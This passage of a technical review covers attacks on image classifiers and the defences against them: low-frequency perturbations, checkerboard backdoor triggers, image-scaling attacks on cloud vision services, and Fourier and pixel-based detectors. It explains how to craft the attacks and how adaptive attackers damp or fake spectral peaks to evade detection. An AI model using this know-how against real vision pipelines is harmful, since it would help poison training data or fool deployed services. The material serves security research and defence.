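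An attacker can get a smoother perturbation without a filter by computing it on an adversarially trained network. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compared two ImageNet models and found that the adversarially trained one produced more low-frequency perturbation. The paper's attack on face recognition therefore starts from an adversarially trained model.

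### The missing test, and a coarser trigger that survives blurring

None of these papers reports running a low-pass attack against SpectralDefense, although that would be the obvious experiment. Harder and colleagues left attacks designed with knowledge of the detector for future work, and Lorenz and colleagues used the standard form of AutoAttack. Guo and colleagues, like Sharma and colleagues, aimed their filtered attacks at classifiers and at defences that clean the image.

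A detector trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 attacks would probably miss a low-pass perturbation, since it seems to rely mostly on high frequencies. The effect of retraining is harder to predict. A photograph's spectrum usually falls off gradually, so a strong perturbation that stops abruptly at one frequency might leave a step that a retrained detector could find. The attacker could respond with a more gradual cut-off.

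Research on backdoors comes closer to providing the missing test. A backdoor attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training pictures so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture containing the trigger. Unlike the attacks described so far, this requires access to the training data, but the trigger, like an adversarial perturbation, has to survive filtering and avoid detection.

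In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the trigger that differs most from the natural variation in photographs. They assumed that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, which makes the best trigger a checkerboard, where every pixel differs as much as possible from the pixels above, below and beside it. This pattern also has the highest frequency a picture can contain, both horizontally and vertically. Adding it at a strength of 10 grey levels to 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures made the model give the chosen label to 95.7% of test pictures containing the trigger.

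FREAK did poorly against this attack, which should be an easy target for a frequency-based detector. FREAK was designed for high-frequency backdoors and checks how the model's top score changes when the Fourier magnitudes are altered. It flagged 49.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images at a false positive rate of 13.9%, and 30.1% of those from a 100-class subset of ImageNet at a false positive rate of 6.8%.

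Blurring was far more effective. Yang and colleagues used a Gaussian blur over 3 by 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the weights 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274 in each direction. It multiplies a wave along a row by

$$0.452 + 0.548\cos\omega$$

For the checkerboard, $\omega=\pi$ and the factor is −0.096. Applying this factor along both rows and columns leaves 0.9% of the trigger, which is less than a tenth of a grey level.

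They made each square of the checkerboard 2 by 2 pixels so that more of the trigger would survive the blur. The trigger then has a frequency of $\pi/2$, where the factor is 0.452, and 20% of its amplitude remains, or about 2 grey levels.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned pictures | Left after the blur | Success after the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel squares | 20 | 0.9% | 0.67% |
| 2-by-2 squares | 100 | 20% | 70.84% |

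Part of the recovery may come from the larger number of poisoned pictures, since Yang and colleagues changed both the number and the pattern at once. The coarser trigger survives the filter better but is harder for the model to learn, so it needs more poisoned pictures. With 20 poisoned pictures and no blur, it succeeded only 33.9% of the time, against 95.7% for single-pixel squares.

The recovery also occurred on the ImageNet subset. After the same blur, the fine pattern succeeded 12.5% of the time with 520 poisoned pictures, and the coarse pattern succeeded 55.6% of the time with 650. On CIFAR-10, the success rates under JPEG compression at quality 75 were 0.8% for the fine pattern and 23.9% for the coarse one. Doubling the coarse trigger's strength at test time raised its success rate to 94.6%.

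Plain averaging over 3 by 3 pixels leaves a ninth of either pattern, and the fine trigger succeeded more often, at 65.1% against 23.9% for the coarse one. Averaging over 5 by 5 pixels leaves one twenty-fifth of either, but there the coarse trigger succeeded more often, at 15.3% against 1.2%. A trigger's success therefore depends on more than how much of its pattern survives.

The FREAK test used only the fine checkerboard, so it does not show whether a lower-frequency trigger would be harder for a Fourier detector to find.

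### Statistics that an attack may leave unchanged

A detector could also use the distribution of the waves' strengths. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI-generated images. Its main test used an attack that adjusts an image generator until the generated pictures pass a substitute detector, without adding noise to the pixels.

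They argue that such attacks shift the mean and variance of DCT coefficients towards those of real photographs but leave the kurtosis largely alone. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of }(c-\mu)^4}{\big(\text{average of }(c-\mu)^2\big)^2}$$

where $c$ is a coefficient and $\mu$ is the mean of the coefficients. For example, nine coefficients of 0 and one of 10 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. So do five coefficients of −2 and five of 4. The kurtosis is about 8.1 for the first set and 1 for the second. Many generators enlarge small internal images, which can leave isolated peaks in the spectrum, and such peaks raise the kurtosis.

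Shahjahan and colleagues added these statistics to six existing detectors. In the clearest case, they replaced the raw DCT coefficients that one detector used with the mean, variance, skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and kurtosis of low, middle and high bands. The strongest attack had lowered the original detector's recall, the share of fake images it catches, by 88.4%, but after the change the loss was 9.8%.

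Their best result was for a detector called D³, whose accuracy under attack rose from 81.9% to 97.15%. The 97.15% version also analysed noise residuals and shuffled patches of the image. Accuracy was 79.6% with only the first three statistics and 97.15% with kurtosis added.

Kurtosis seems unlikely to have caused that jump. As the paper describes it, the DCT in D³ combines three feature vectors instead of running over the image, and the sizes given imply that each kurtosis is computed from only three numbers. The kurtosis of three numbers is always 1.5 unless all three are equal, so −1, 0, 1 and −2, 1, 1 give the same value. Something else in the fourth-order version, such as a difference in training, may account for the improvement. The simpler DCT detector does not have this problem because it uses many coefficients from the image itself.

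The benefit was also much smaller on images altered by adversarial noise, which is closer to the perturbations considered here. On RAID, a collection of such images, the improved D³ raised average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) from 0.857 to 0.8725.

In what they call a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on the improved DCT detector. They adjusted fake images until the kurtosis in each frequency band matched that of real photographs, which lowered recall by about 30%. An attack that ignored kurtosis had already lowered recall by 27.8%, so matching this one statistic helped the attacker little. A stronger attack could target the detector's whole score instead.

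## Image-scaling attacks and the periodic peaks they leave

An image-scaling attack targets the program that shrinks a picture before it reaches the classifier. The attacker alters a large photograph so that its shrunken version shows something else. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They made a picture that people see as a sheep but that Baidu's image-recognition service labelled "Grey Wolf" with a confidence of 0.94. Individual pixels may change far more than in the attacks described so far, but the changed pixels are spaced at regular intervals across the picture, and this regularity shows up in the Fourier spectrum.

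### Finding the smallest change

The attacker chooses two pictures: a large source $S$, which people should see, and a small target $T$, which the model should receive. The attack then looks for the smallest perturbation $\Delta$ that turns one into the other during shrinking:

$$\min_\Delta \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty \le \tau, \qquad 0\le S+\Delta\le 255$$

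The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to the large picture. The tolerance $\tau$ limits how far any pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from the target. Xiao and colleagues set it to 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 grey levels. Unlike the budget $\epsilon$ in PGD, $\tau$ does not limit the changes to the large picture.

The problem is easy to solve because shrinking only computes weighted sums, apart from the final rounding. For a whole picture $X$, it amounts to two matrix multiplications:

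$$\mathrm{scale}(X) = L\,X\,R$$

Here $R$ shrinks the picture horizontally and $L$ shrinks it vertically. An attacker who hasn't seen the source code can find both matrices by shrinking a black picture with a white diagonal and reading the weights from the result.

Common libraries shrink images horizontally and then vertically, so the attack works backwards. It computes a narrow intermediate picture that shrinks vertically to the target, and then a full-size picture that shrinks horizontally to the intermediate one. It solves a separate small optimisation problem for each column or row.

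For a single target pixel, the solution has a simple form. Suppose the scaler gives the source pixels weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and the target pixel has to be $c$ grey levels brighter than the unaltered source would make it. If no other target pixel uses the same source pixels and no value leaves the valid range, the smallest exact change is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{c\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

At a scaling ratio of 4, each target pixel corresponds to a block of 16 source pixels. A nearest-neighbour scaler reads only one of them, so the attacker changes that pixel by $c$ and leaves the other 15 unchanged. If the scaler averages all 16 equally, the attacker has to change every pixel by $c$. The whole block then takes on the brightness of the target, so people can see the target.

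### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the size of the shrunken image, but nothing about the model. The model receives an image very close to $T$, which can be an ordinary photograph of a wolf, so "wolf" is the correct label for that image. Making the model robust to small perturbations doesn't help, because the image it receives need not contain any.

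Commercial services don't publish their scaling settings, but there are few enough plausible ones to test. Xiao and colleagues considered 100 sizes, from 201 to 300 pixels a side, with two libraries and three algorithms, for a total of 600 combinations. They hid pictures of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in different parts of a white image, so that each animal would appear under only one combination. Each image tested four combinations, so 150 images covered all 600. The researchers inferred sizes of 224 pixels for Aliyun and Tencent, 227 for Microsoft Azure and 256 for Baidu.

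They then hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other subjects, all 800 by 600 pixels. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every one. Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

Other processing before the resize can spoil the attack. Cropping shifts the pixels that the scaler reads, and blurring mixes them with their neighbours. An attacker who knows these steps can sometimes compensate for them. Repeated resizing also matters, because two reductions to half size generally give a different result from one reduction to a quarter, as Shocher (2026) notes in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*. The choice of images also limits the attack, since hiding a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots.

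### Why some scalers are vulnerable

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to two quantities: the scaling ratio $r$ and the width of the interpolation kernel. A kernel narrower than $r$ skips some pixels entirely. With the same ratio and kernel width in both directions,

$$\text{share of pixels read} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\text{kernel width}}{r}\right)^2$$

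When an image is shrunk by a factor of 4 in each dimension, a kernel one pixel wide uses 1 of every 16 pixels, and a kernel two pixels wide uses at most 4. A kernel four pixels wide can use all 16, but it weights them unequally. The smallest change that produces the attacker's target is proportional to these weights. For a new pixel midway between two old ones, the bicubic weights are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, so the attack changes the inner pixels nine times as much as the outer ones.

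The attacker usually can't choose the scaling kernel but can often choose the scaling ratio by supplying a larger image. Doubling the image's width and height cuts the share of pixels that the scaler reads by a factor of four.

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries, OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0, and found these kernel widths:

| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
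|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | $2r$ |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | $4r$ |
| Lanczos | 8 | – | $6r$ |
| Area | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |

Pillow widens its kernels in proportion to the downscaling ratio, except in nearest-neighbour mode. At a ratio of 4, its bilinear kernel is 8 pixels wide, so neighbouring kernels overlap and most source pixels affect several target pixels.

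At some scaling ratios, OpenCV and TensorFlow are even more vulnerable than one would expect from their kernel widths. When the new pixels fall exactly on old ones, the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels all behave like nearest-neighbour scaling. This happens at every odd whole-number ratio in OpenCV, and at every whole-number ratio in the TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined.

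This makes Xiao and colleagues' tests on their own software less informative than they seem. They shrank 672-by-224-pixel pictures to 224 by 224, a ratio of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. At these ratios, OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic modes read only one pixel in three. Their cloud tests, which used 800-by-600 pictures, generally did not have this advantage.

Quiring and colleagues tested a wider range of ratios, from 2 to 10, on 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures. They counted the first half of the attack as successful if at least one of the top five labels that the classifier VGG-19 gave the shrunken picture was also among its top five for the target. By this measure, the attack worked on every pair for every algorithm in this experiment except Pillow's bilinear mode, where it worked on 87%.

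The attack must also hide the target image from people, and its success at this depended on the library. In a study with 36 participants, people missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic modes, they always noticed the hidden image.

Later versions have changed some defaults. According to PyTorch's documentation, its image-resizing function has widened bilinear and bicubic kernels by default since version 0.17 of its vision library, for its own data format as well as for Pillow images. TensorFlow 2 has a corresponding option, but it is off by default. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), which studies how resizing affects the evaluation of image generators, also found that Pillow's results were consistently free of the aliasing caused by skipped pixels.

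### Two ways of preventing the attack

The simplest remedy is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight. If an attack made for nearest-neighbour scaling changes one pixel in 16 by 160 grey levels, the average changes by 10. In Quiring and colleagues' tests, the noise that remained in the scaled-down image was too weak to produce the attacker's label, but it sometimes made the classifier choose a wrong one.

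An adaptive attacker can attack the block averages directly. Quiring and colleagues tried two such attacks, one that changes all the pixels in a block slightly and one that sets as few as possible to black or white. Both produced the target label every time, but parts of the target were visible in every large picture. The second attack usually had to change about half the pixels. Choosing a source that already resembled the target did not hide the target either.

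They also adapted the attack to Pillow by letting it change two pixels freely and limiting all other changes to 10 grey levels. At ratios between 4 and 5, this failed on all 120 pairs with bilinear scaling. It worked on one pair with bicubic scaling, but obvious traces of the target revealed the attack.

Area scaling prevents an attacker from controlling what the model receives while hiding it from people, but it can still remove details that people see. If one pixel in a block gets 10 grey levels brighter and another gets 10 darker, the average stays the same. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this kind of cancellation to make pairs of pictures that visibly differ at full size and call for opposite answers to the same question, but are identical bit for bit after shrinking. Vision-language models produced exactly equal scores for the two pictures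 in all 18 pairs tested. The researchers also proved that every scaler with whole-number weights, which many libraries use for speed, maps some nonzero pattern of whole-number changes to zero, although at some ratios the pattern may be too large for an 8-bit picture.

The other remedy keeps the vulnerable scaler but repairs the pixels it reads before scaling. The defender knows the scaler and the output size, so can identify these pixels exactly. Quiring and colleagues' selective median filter replaces each one with the median of the pixels in a $2r$ by $2r$ window, excluding every pixel that the scaler reads. At a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, the window holds 64 pixels, of which the scaler reads four, leaving 60 for the median.

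The filter stopped every attack that had worked against OpenCV, TensorFlow or Pillow's nearest-neighbour mode. Unlike area scaling, it also restored the source picture's original label in at least 99.6% of cases, and it preserved the label of at least 98.9% of unmodified pictures. A faster version takes a random pixel from the window instead of the median. It stopped the same attacks but restored the original label less often, in 88.1% to 97.7% of cases.

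To defeat the median filter, an attacker has to control about half the pixels in each window. The adaptive attacks that Quiring and colleagues tried had little success until they could change about 40% of the pixels, and changing 20% already left clear traces. The filter depends on pixels that the scaling kernel doesn't read. A kernel that reads every pixel leaves none for the filter, but it also makes the attack much harder to hide.

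### Why changes on a grid produce peaks

Neither remedy tells the defender that someone attempted an attack. For that, the defender can use the regular spacing of the changed pixels.

Take a single row of $N$ pixels that a nearest-neighbour scaler shrinks to $M$, with a whole-number ratio $r=N/M$. To set target pixel $p$, the attacker changes source pixel $rp$ by $d(p)$ and leaves the pixels in between alone. The perturbation is therefore the short list of changes $d$ with $r-1$ zeros after each entry. Its Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$ is

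$$P(k)=\sum_{p=0}^{M-1} d(p)\,e^{-2\pi i\,k\,rp/N}=\sum_{p=0}^{M-1} d(p)\,e^{-2\pi i\,kp/M}$$

The second sum is the Fourier transform of the short list. Adding $M$ to $k$ multiplies each term by $e^{-2\pi i p}$, which is 1, so the values repeat every $M$ frequencies. The perturbation's spectrum thus consists of $r$ identical copies of the spectrum of $d$. If the scaler reads, say, the second pixel of each block instead of the first, only the phases change.

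This is a standard result in signal processing. In *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*, Smith (2007) gives the example of stretching the list 4, 1, 2 to 4, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0. The short list's spectrum has magnitudes 7, 2.65 and 2.65, and the long list's spectrum contains that sequence three times in a row.

In two dimensions, the copies form a grid. For example, a system that shrinks an 896 by 896 pixel picture to 224 by 224 by nearest-neighbour scaling reads 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels, or 1 in 16. The spectrum of the perturbation then contains 16 copies, centred on the frequencies 0, 224, 448 and 672 in each direction. (Frequency 672 is the same as −224, because frequencies wrap around at 896.) One copy lies at the centre of the spectrum, where the photograph's low frequencies hide it. The other 15 are centred on frequencies whose waves repeat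 every two or four pixels in at least one direction, where photographs usually have little energy.

Each copy has a peak in the middle because $d$, the difference between two photographs, varies smoothly over large areas. Its low frequencies are therefore strong, and every copy repeats them. The coefficient at the exact middle of a copy is the sum of all the changes. If the two photographs have the same average brightness, this sum is zero, but the neighbouring coefficients can still be large. The peak is therefore a small bright patch around the predicted position, and the centre of the patch may be dark.

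The changes add up, whereas noise mostly cancels out. If the target is on average 10 grey levels brighter than the source at the pixels the scaler reads, the changes sum to about 502,000. If the photograph has independent noise of 5 grey levels in every pixel, a typical noise coefficient has a magnitude of $5\sqrt{802{,}816}$, or about 4,500, so the peak is more than 100 times as strong.

An attacker who changes only a small patch of the target, for example to hide a backdoor trigger, leaves much weaker peaks. If the same average change covers only 1% of the target, the sum is about 5,000, hardly above the noise. The peaks stay in the same places wherever the patch is, because their positions depend only on the spacing of the changed pixels.

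Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) derived the same positions in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, starting from a model of the block pattern that JPEG compression leaves. A defender who knows the image's size before and after shrinking can calculate these positions without knowing the target picture or the machine-learning model.

### Non-integer ratios and wider kernels

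When the ratio is not a whole number, the changed pixels can't be evenly spaced. Shrinking a row of 560 pixels to 224 gives a ratio of 2.5. If the scaler rounds positions down, it reads pixels 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 and so on, in alternating steps of two and three. The pattern repeats every five pixels, so peaks can appear at all multiples of 560/5 = 112, not just multiples of 224.

If every change is the same size, the peaks at ±224 are 81% as strong as the peak at frequency zero, and the additional peaks at ±112 are 31% as strong. Quiring, Müller and Rieck also conclude that a non-integer ratio adds smaller peaks but leaves the main ones at multiples of the target size.

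With a wider kernel, the attacker has to change several pixels in each block, which multiplies the copies by the spectrum of the pattern of changes within a block. At a ratio of 4, OpenCV's bilinear kernel averages two adjacent pixels in each row, so the smallest change alters both equally. The table compares the strength of the peaks along a row for changes of the same size per pixel, assuming no pixel value is at the limit of the brightness range.

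| Changed pixels in each group of four | Frequency 0 | Frequencies ±224 | Frequency 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (nearest-neighbour) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two adjacent (OpenCV bilinear) | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| All four (area) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In a two-dimensional image, the horizontal and vertical factors multiply. With the bilinear kernel, the seven peaks that involve frequency 448 disappear, which suggests that some peak positions may be empty in a real attack. The other eight peaks become 2 to 2.8 times as strong as under nearest-neighbour scaling. This increase fits Quiring, Müller and Rieck's finding that peaks become more prominent with larger kernels, because the attack has to change more pixels.

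All 15 peaks disappear in an attack on area scaling, because the attack changes whole blocks evenly and leaves no fine pattern inside them. But this also makes the target image visible before downscaling.

### Peaks in ordinary pictures

Any regularly repeating texture produces peaks in the spectrum, so peaks do not prove an attack. Quiring, Müller and Rieck show two untouched ImageNet photographs with clear peaks. In one, the bars of a car's radiator grille cause the peaks. An earlier detector, which counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, would have flagged both photographs.

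The position of a natural peak depends on the spacing of the texture. Bars that repeat every 10 pixels across a picture 896 pixels wide produce a peak near frequency 90, far from the multiples of 224 where an attack at a ratio of 4 produces peaks. Bars that repeat every 8 pixels produce a peak at 112 and usually weaker ones at 224, 336 and 448, and those at 224 and 448 coincide with the attack's. But parallel bars produce peaks along only one line through the centre of the spectrum, while the nearest-neighbour attack produces them across the whole grid. Perspective also varies the spacing of real bars, which smears their peaks. Woven fabric is harder to distinguish from an attack because its threads repeat in two directions.

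Ordinary processing can leave peaks in the same places. JPEG compresses pictures in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and strong compression can leave visible edges between the blocks. In an 896-pixel picture, these edges produce peaks at multiples of 112, so every second peak falls on a multiple of 224.

Enlarging a picture can also leave energy near these positions. In signal processing, as Smith explains, enlarging means inserting zeros between the samples and then applying a low-pass filter. The zeros create the same copies as the attack. An ideal filter would remove all but the central copy, but the short kernels in common use remove the others only partly. An untampered 224-pixel thumbnail enlarged to 896 pixels can therefore have faint remnants of the copies around the multiples of 224.

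## Detecting image-scaling attacks, with and without an adaptive attacker

Enlarged thumbnails, JPEG blocks and woven fabric can all leave energy at the same frequencies as a scaling attack, so a little energy there doesn't prove there was an attack. A detector has to measure how strong the peaks are and how closely their positions match those an attack would produce, or look for the attack in the pixels instead.

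Quiring, Müller and Rieck point out that a detector, unlike area scaling or the selective median filter, lets a defender check a set of training images and perhaps find out who tampered with it. It also suits closed systems in which nobody can replace the scaler.

### Decamouflage

An early detector came from Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*. It runs three separate checks on a picture and takes a majority vote:

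- **Rescaling.** The detector shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph only loses fine detail, but an attack image turns into the attacker's target.
- **Minimum filter.** This replaces each pixel by the darkest one in a small neighbourhood. Isolated dark pixels grow into blocks, which can make a hidden picture visible. The detector again compares the result with the original.
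- **Peak counting.** The detector counts the bright points in the Fourier spectrum and suspects an attack if it finds more than one.

The two comparisons need a measure of difference. One option is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between pixels. Another is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which for two pictures $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}$$

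Here $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that keep the denominator away from zero. SSIM is 1 for identical pictures, and it is close to the correlation between the two pictures if they have the same average and variance.

Kim and colleagues chose their thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 original and 1,000 attack images in each. Rescaling with MSE was 99.9% accurate, the minimum filter with SSIM 99.3%, and peak counting 98.9%. The vote was 99.9% accurate, or 99.8% when they set the thresholds without using any attack images. Peak counting took 3 milliseconds per image on an ordinary PC.

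They expected the vote to hinder adaptive attackers, who would have to get past several checks at once. But the vote is decided by a majority of three checks, so an attacker needs to get past only two. They did not run such an attack.

One of their findings cannot be right as it stands. They reported that MSE separated attacks almost perfectly but that the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) did not. For 8-bit pictures,

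$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}255 - 10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE}$$

so PSNR ranks pictures exactly as MSE does, only in reverse. Their MSE threshold of about 1,715 is the same as a PSNR threshold of 15.8 decibels. Quiring, Müller and Rieck suspect an integer overflow in the code. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 10 − 20 gives 246 instead of −10. In their own tests the two measures performed identically.

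### Looking only where an attack would leave peaks

Decamouflage counts peaks in the frequency spectrum regardless of their position. Quiring, Müller and Rieck's two frequency detectors use the positions where an attack would produce peaks, which can be calculated from the image's size before and after shrinking. Both detectors skip the centre of the spectrum, where every photograph has high magnitudes.

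The peak-spectrum detector places a square window, about ten coefficients wide, around each expected position. It averages the log magnitudes inside all the windows and ranks this average against the whole spectrum. A rank of 99 means the average is higher than 99% of the coefficients. Because the detector uses a rank, sharp and blurred photographs get comparable scores.

The peak-distance detector cuts the spectrum into excerpts, one for each expected peak. In each excerpt, it measures how far the strongest coefficient lies from the expected position. The score is the average distance, and a small score indicates an attack. For example, when a system shrinks 896 pixels to 224, a full excerpt is 224 coefficients wide, with the expected peak in the middle. In an ordinary photograph, the strongest coefficient tends to lie on the side facing the centre of the spectrum, where frequencies are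 lower, perhaps 100 positions from the expected peak. In an attack image, it should be only a few positions away.

The two detectors use different evidence. A peak's strength doesn't affect peak distance as long as nothing else in the excerpt is stronger. Peak spectrum depends almost entirely on what is inside its windows, since anything outside them only slightly affects the ranking.

### Repairing the picture and checking what changed

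The spatial detectors work on pixels. Besides rescaling, Quiring, Müller and Rieck tried a new method, the clean filter. It applies the selective median filter, which repairs every pixel that the scaler reads, and then compares the result with the input image. Unlike the minimum filter in Decamouflage, which treats all pixels alike, the clean filter changes only those that an attacker would have used.

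Nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 4 reads 1 pixel in 16. If an attack has changed each of these pixels by 80 grey levels and the filter restores them, the MSE between the images before and after filtering is $80^2/16 = 400$, which is a PSNR of 22.1 decibels. In an ordinary photograph a pixel resembles its neighbours, and the filter might change it by only 8 levels. The MSE is then 4 and the PSNR 42.1 decibels, so a threshold between the two PSNR values is easy to find.

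### The test

Quiring, Müller and Rieck made 1,000 pairs of unrelated ImageNet photographs, with varied scaling ratios, and hid one photograph of each pair (the target) inside the other (the source). They used seven scalers: the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic modes of OpenCV and TensorFlow, and Pillow's nearest-neighbour mode. They kept only attack images that looked like the source and produced the target when scaled, which left 585 for each scaler, and added 585 clean photographs. They used half of the pictures to set each detector's threshold, at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other half to test it.

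They also tested two attacks that make smaller changes. In the overlay attack, the shrunken picture is a blend of 30% target and 70% source. In the local attack, it is the source with a small backdoor trigger, a black box of 225 pixels (0.45% of the picture) in the lower left corner. People who look through the full-size training pictures can't see the trigger, because it appears only in the shrunken versions used to train the model.

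The table gives average accuracy over the seven scalers. Equal numbers of clean and attack images went into these tests, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Whole picture | Overlay | Small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Clean filter (median, SSIM) | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Rescaling, histograms | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
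| Rescaling, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Peak counting, adjusted threshold | 76.7% | 60% or less | 49.6% |
| Peak counting, as in Decamouflage | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |

Several different detectors are nearly perfect against whole-picture attacks. Neither peak detector raised a false alarm, but the test had only about 293 clean photographs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be 1%, which is too high for a service where attacks are rare. Testing seven scalers adds little evidence about this rate, because the expected peak positions are the same for all of them.

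Quiring, Müller and Rieck report an accuracy of 50% and a false positive rate of 0% for peak counting, which means that the detector flagged no images, attacks included. They attribute its failure to the peaks that natural textures produce, but those would cause false alarms, and there were none. The detector may instead have failed because Decamouflage counts only points within a set distance of the spectrum's centre and so misses peaks further out. The 98.9% that Kim and colleagues measured did not hold in this test.

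The overlay attack uses a fainter target, which affects the two kinds of detector differently. A blend of 30% needs changes only 30% as large, so the peaks fall to 30% of their strength. A peak more than 100 times as strong as the noise, as in the earlier example, would still be more than 30 times as strong. The squared error, however, falls to 9% of its original value, which raises the PSNR by about 10 decibels and brings it much closer to that of a clean photograph. Quiring, Müller and Rieck give no success rate for the overlays, and a classifier may well still recognise the source in many of them.

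### Why small triggers are harder to find

Most spatial detectors compare whole pictures, and a small trigger hardly affects such a comparison. In the clean-filter example, a trigger that changes 225 pixels by 80 levels lowers the PSNR from 42.1 to 40.5 decibels. PSNR varies far more than that among ordinary photographs.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck therefore designed two detectors that compare small patches. The patch-clean filter shrinks the incoming picture and its repaired version, computes the PSNR between them for each patch, and subtracts the lowest value from the average. A trigger alters only a few patches, so the difference is large. When an attack replaces the whole picture, every patch scores low and the difference disappears, which is why the same detector scored 50% on whole-picture attacks.

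The targeted version works on the full-size picture and uses only the pixels the scaler reads. For each patch, it takes the 60th percentile of the changes the repair made, then compares the highest patch value with the average. Its accuracy was 76.4% on small triggers and 96.5% on whole pictures. The plain patch-clean filter scored 75.7% on triggers.

These accuracies sound better than they are. With equal numbers of clean and attack images, an accuracy $a$ and a false positive rate $f$ imply that the detector caught a share

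$$t = 2a - 1 + f$$

of the attacks. Peak spectrum, at 89.8%, caught about 81% of the triggers, and peak distance about 63%. The two patch detectors caught 53 to 54%. Quiring, Müller and Rieck write that the spatial methods detect at least three out of four of these attacks, but this reads the accuracy as a detection rate, and the real figure is little more than half.

Detection also depends on the trigger's appearance. Peak spectrum scored 93.0% on a black circle of 305 pixels, which is larger than the box, but only 78.8% on a rainbow-coloured box. By the same calculation, it missed about 40% of the rainbow boxes. Quiring, Müller and Rieck attribute the lower score to the mixed colours, which produce weaker peaks.

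The arithmetic of the peaks supports them. If a black box darkens 225 pixels by 100 levels each, the changes add up to 22,500 in the middle of a peak, five times the typical noise coefficient of 4,500 in the earlier example. A coloured box brightens some values and darkens others, so the changes largely cancel in the sum and their energy moves to other frequencies. For example, if bright and dark bands of three pixels each alternated across the trigger, the energy would move about 37 coefficients away from the expected position, well outside the detector's window.

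The defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like. When Quiring, Müller and Rieck tuned the detectors on one kind of trigger and tested them on another, accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. This is expected, since the threshold comes from the clean photographs.

The choice of scaler matters more. In TensorFlow, peak spectrum's accuracy on the black box rose from 84.8% with nearest-neighbour scaling to 94.4% with bilinear, while the targeted patch detector's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.7%, and to 62.0% with bicubic. A wider kernel strengthens the peaks, but it also gives the filter more pixels to repair, so even clean images change more. With OpenCV's bicubic mode, the targeted detector's accuracy was 56.5%, and it caught about one trigger in seven.

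How much a missed trigger matters depends on the use. A backdoor can work with few poisoned pictures, so removing four fifths of them may not remove it. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 68% of the time when 1% of the training set was poisoned. But a defender who finds several poisoned pictures in one collection knows that someone has tampered with it, and can discard the rest from that source.

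### Attacks on the peak detectors

Quiring, Müller and Rieck then acted as adaptive attackers and altered the spectrum of finished attack images. They weakened the coefficients inside the windows that the peak spectrum detector examines. To evade the peak distance detector, they added decoy peaks elsewhere, so that the strongest coefficient in an excerpt no longer lay near the expected position.

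The accuracies they report should be interpreted carefully, because the mix of pictures seems to have changed. When they removed the expected peaks of whole-picture attacks entirely, accuracy was 33.37% for every scaler. That equals 293 / (293 + 585), so these tests apparently set all 585 attack images against the 293 clean test photographs. On that mix, 33.37% means that the detector passed every clean picture and caught no attack. A detector that flags nothing would score 50% in a balanced test.

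The results for unaltered triggers support this reading. Peak spectrum's accuracy on them is 87.1% in the new test. Given the new mix, this again means it caught about 81% of them. The table uses the same mix to estimate the share of attacks caught.

| Attack | Detector | Accuracy | Attacks caught (estimate) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, unaltered | Peak spectrum | 99.9% | almost all | 100% |
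| Whole picture, peaks damped to a fifth | Peak spectrum | 63.1% | 45% | 83.7% |
| Trigger, unaltered | Peak spectrum | 87.1% | 81% | 77.6% |
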